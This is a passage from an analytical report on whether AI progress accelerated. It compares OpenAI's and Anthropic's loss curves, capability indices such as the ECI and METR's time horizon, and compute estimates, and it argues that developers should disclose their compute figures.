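Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, is a partial check on whether the acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which may partly explain the difference. This favours gw's explanation, at least for the size of OpenAI's break.

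The levels of the two curves are not comparable because the companies measured loss on different data. Repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel, so the same model can have a lower loss on the code. The tokenizers may differ too. Even the slopes are hard to compare, since easily predicted text leaves less room for improvement. The dates of breaks are safer to compare, if each company kept its test unchanged.

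A faster fall in Anthropic's loss wouldn't establish a break in its compute either. According to McCandlish, most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so better methods may explain much of the improvement.

### Capability indices

An index such as the ECI measures what users get from a model, including the effects of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Growth on METR's Time Horizon, which measures how long a task models can complete, accelerated by 40% six months later, in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

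Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several explanations by fitting curves to early data and checking how well they predicted later scores. It found acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three measures best, with progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models. Smoothly accelerating curves, which have no break date, also did well on some measures. A fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

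None of this requires faster growth in training compute. The table sets ECI scores beside the compute estimates for five models.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | up to 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | up to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
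| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 4 and o3 have the same score, although Grok 4 probably used at least eight times as much compute. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives slightly different scores for GPT-4o and o3, 127 and 149, and notes that their pretraining losses were about the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

The break in the best score may also reflect a change at only one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts that began in 2024, argues that only OpenAI's models accelerated that year. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and its models then took the lead. A chart of the best score at each date combines different companies' trends, so its breaks depend partly on which company is ahead.

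In 2026 the disagreement between measures reversed. OpenAI's loss broke sharply, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index had a break at that time. METR suggested a possible reason in a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, because both indices let models write at length before answering. If the balance between the two abilities shifted at OpenAI, its loss and its capability scores would break at different dates. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual research.

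The absence of a capability break in 2026 may not last. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, set an ECI record of 174. Bogaart and colleagues describe this score as above the previous trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is a single data point.

### Disclosures that would help most

Developers could make breaks much easier to date by publishing a compute range for each model, even without exact totals. Based on GPT-4.5's likely cluster, OpenAI's compute could have grown by 2.4x to 5.4x a year since GPT-4. If OpenAI said, for example, that GPT-4.5 took between 2 and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch's value for GPT-4 is right, the estimated growth rate would narrow to 3.2x to 4.5x a year. An upper limit alone, such as Anthropic's 10²⁶ FLOP, can rule out fast growth but not a stall.

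A figure for a model's total training compute should come with the share used for reinforcement learning. If one model uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning and its successor uses 50%, pretraining compute falls by about half even if the total stays the same. Analysts could then track pretraining and total compute separately, and compare loss with pretraining compute.

Developers should also state the number format, because switching to 8-bit training raises the total without any new chips. Those that use several formats could report the operations in each. Analysts could then tell whether a larger cluster or a change of format raised the total.

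Ratios of training compute between models would be enough to measure a single company's growth rate. OpenAI could say that one model took three times the compute of its predecessor without revealing either total, much as its GPT-4 report plotted compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. Absolute figures would still be needed to tell which company's models are at the frontier.

Labs have commercial reasons to resist disclosure. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing loss gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety standards more urgent. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Compute figures are sensitive for a similar reason. Rivals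 could combine them with a published loss or benchmark score to work out how efficient a company's methods are. Analysts need the same information to separate the effects of compute from those of algorithms.

Disclosing compute figures a year or two late would reduce that conflict. Old figures are less useful to competitors but nearly as useful for dating breaks, since analysts have to wait for later models anyway to tell a change in trend from an unusual release.
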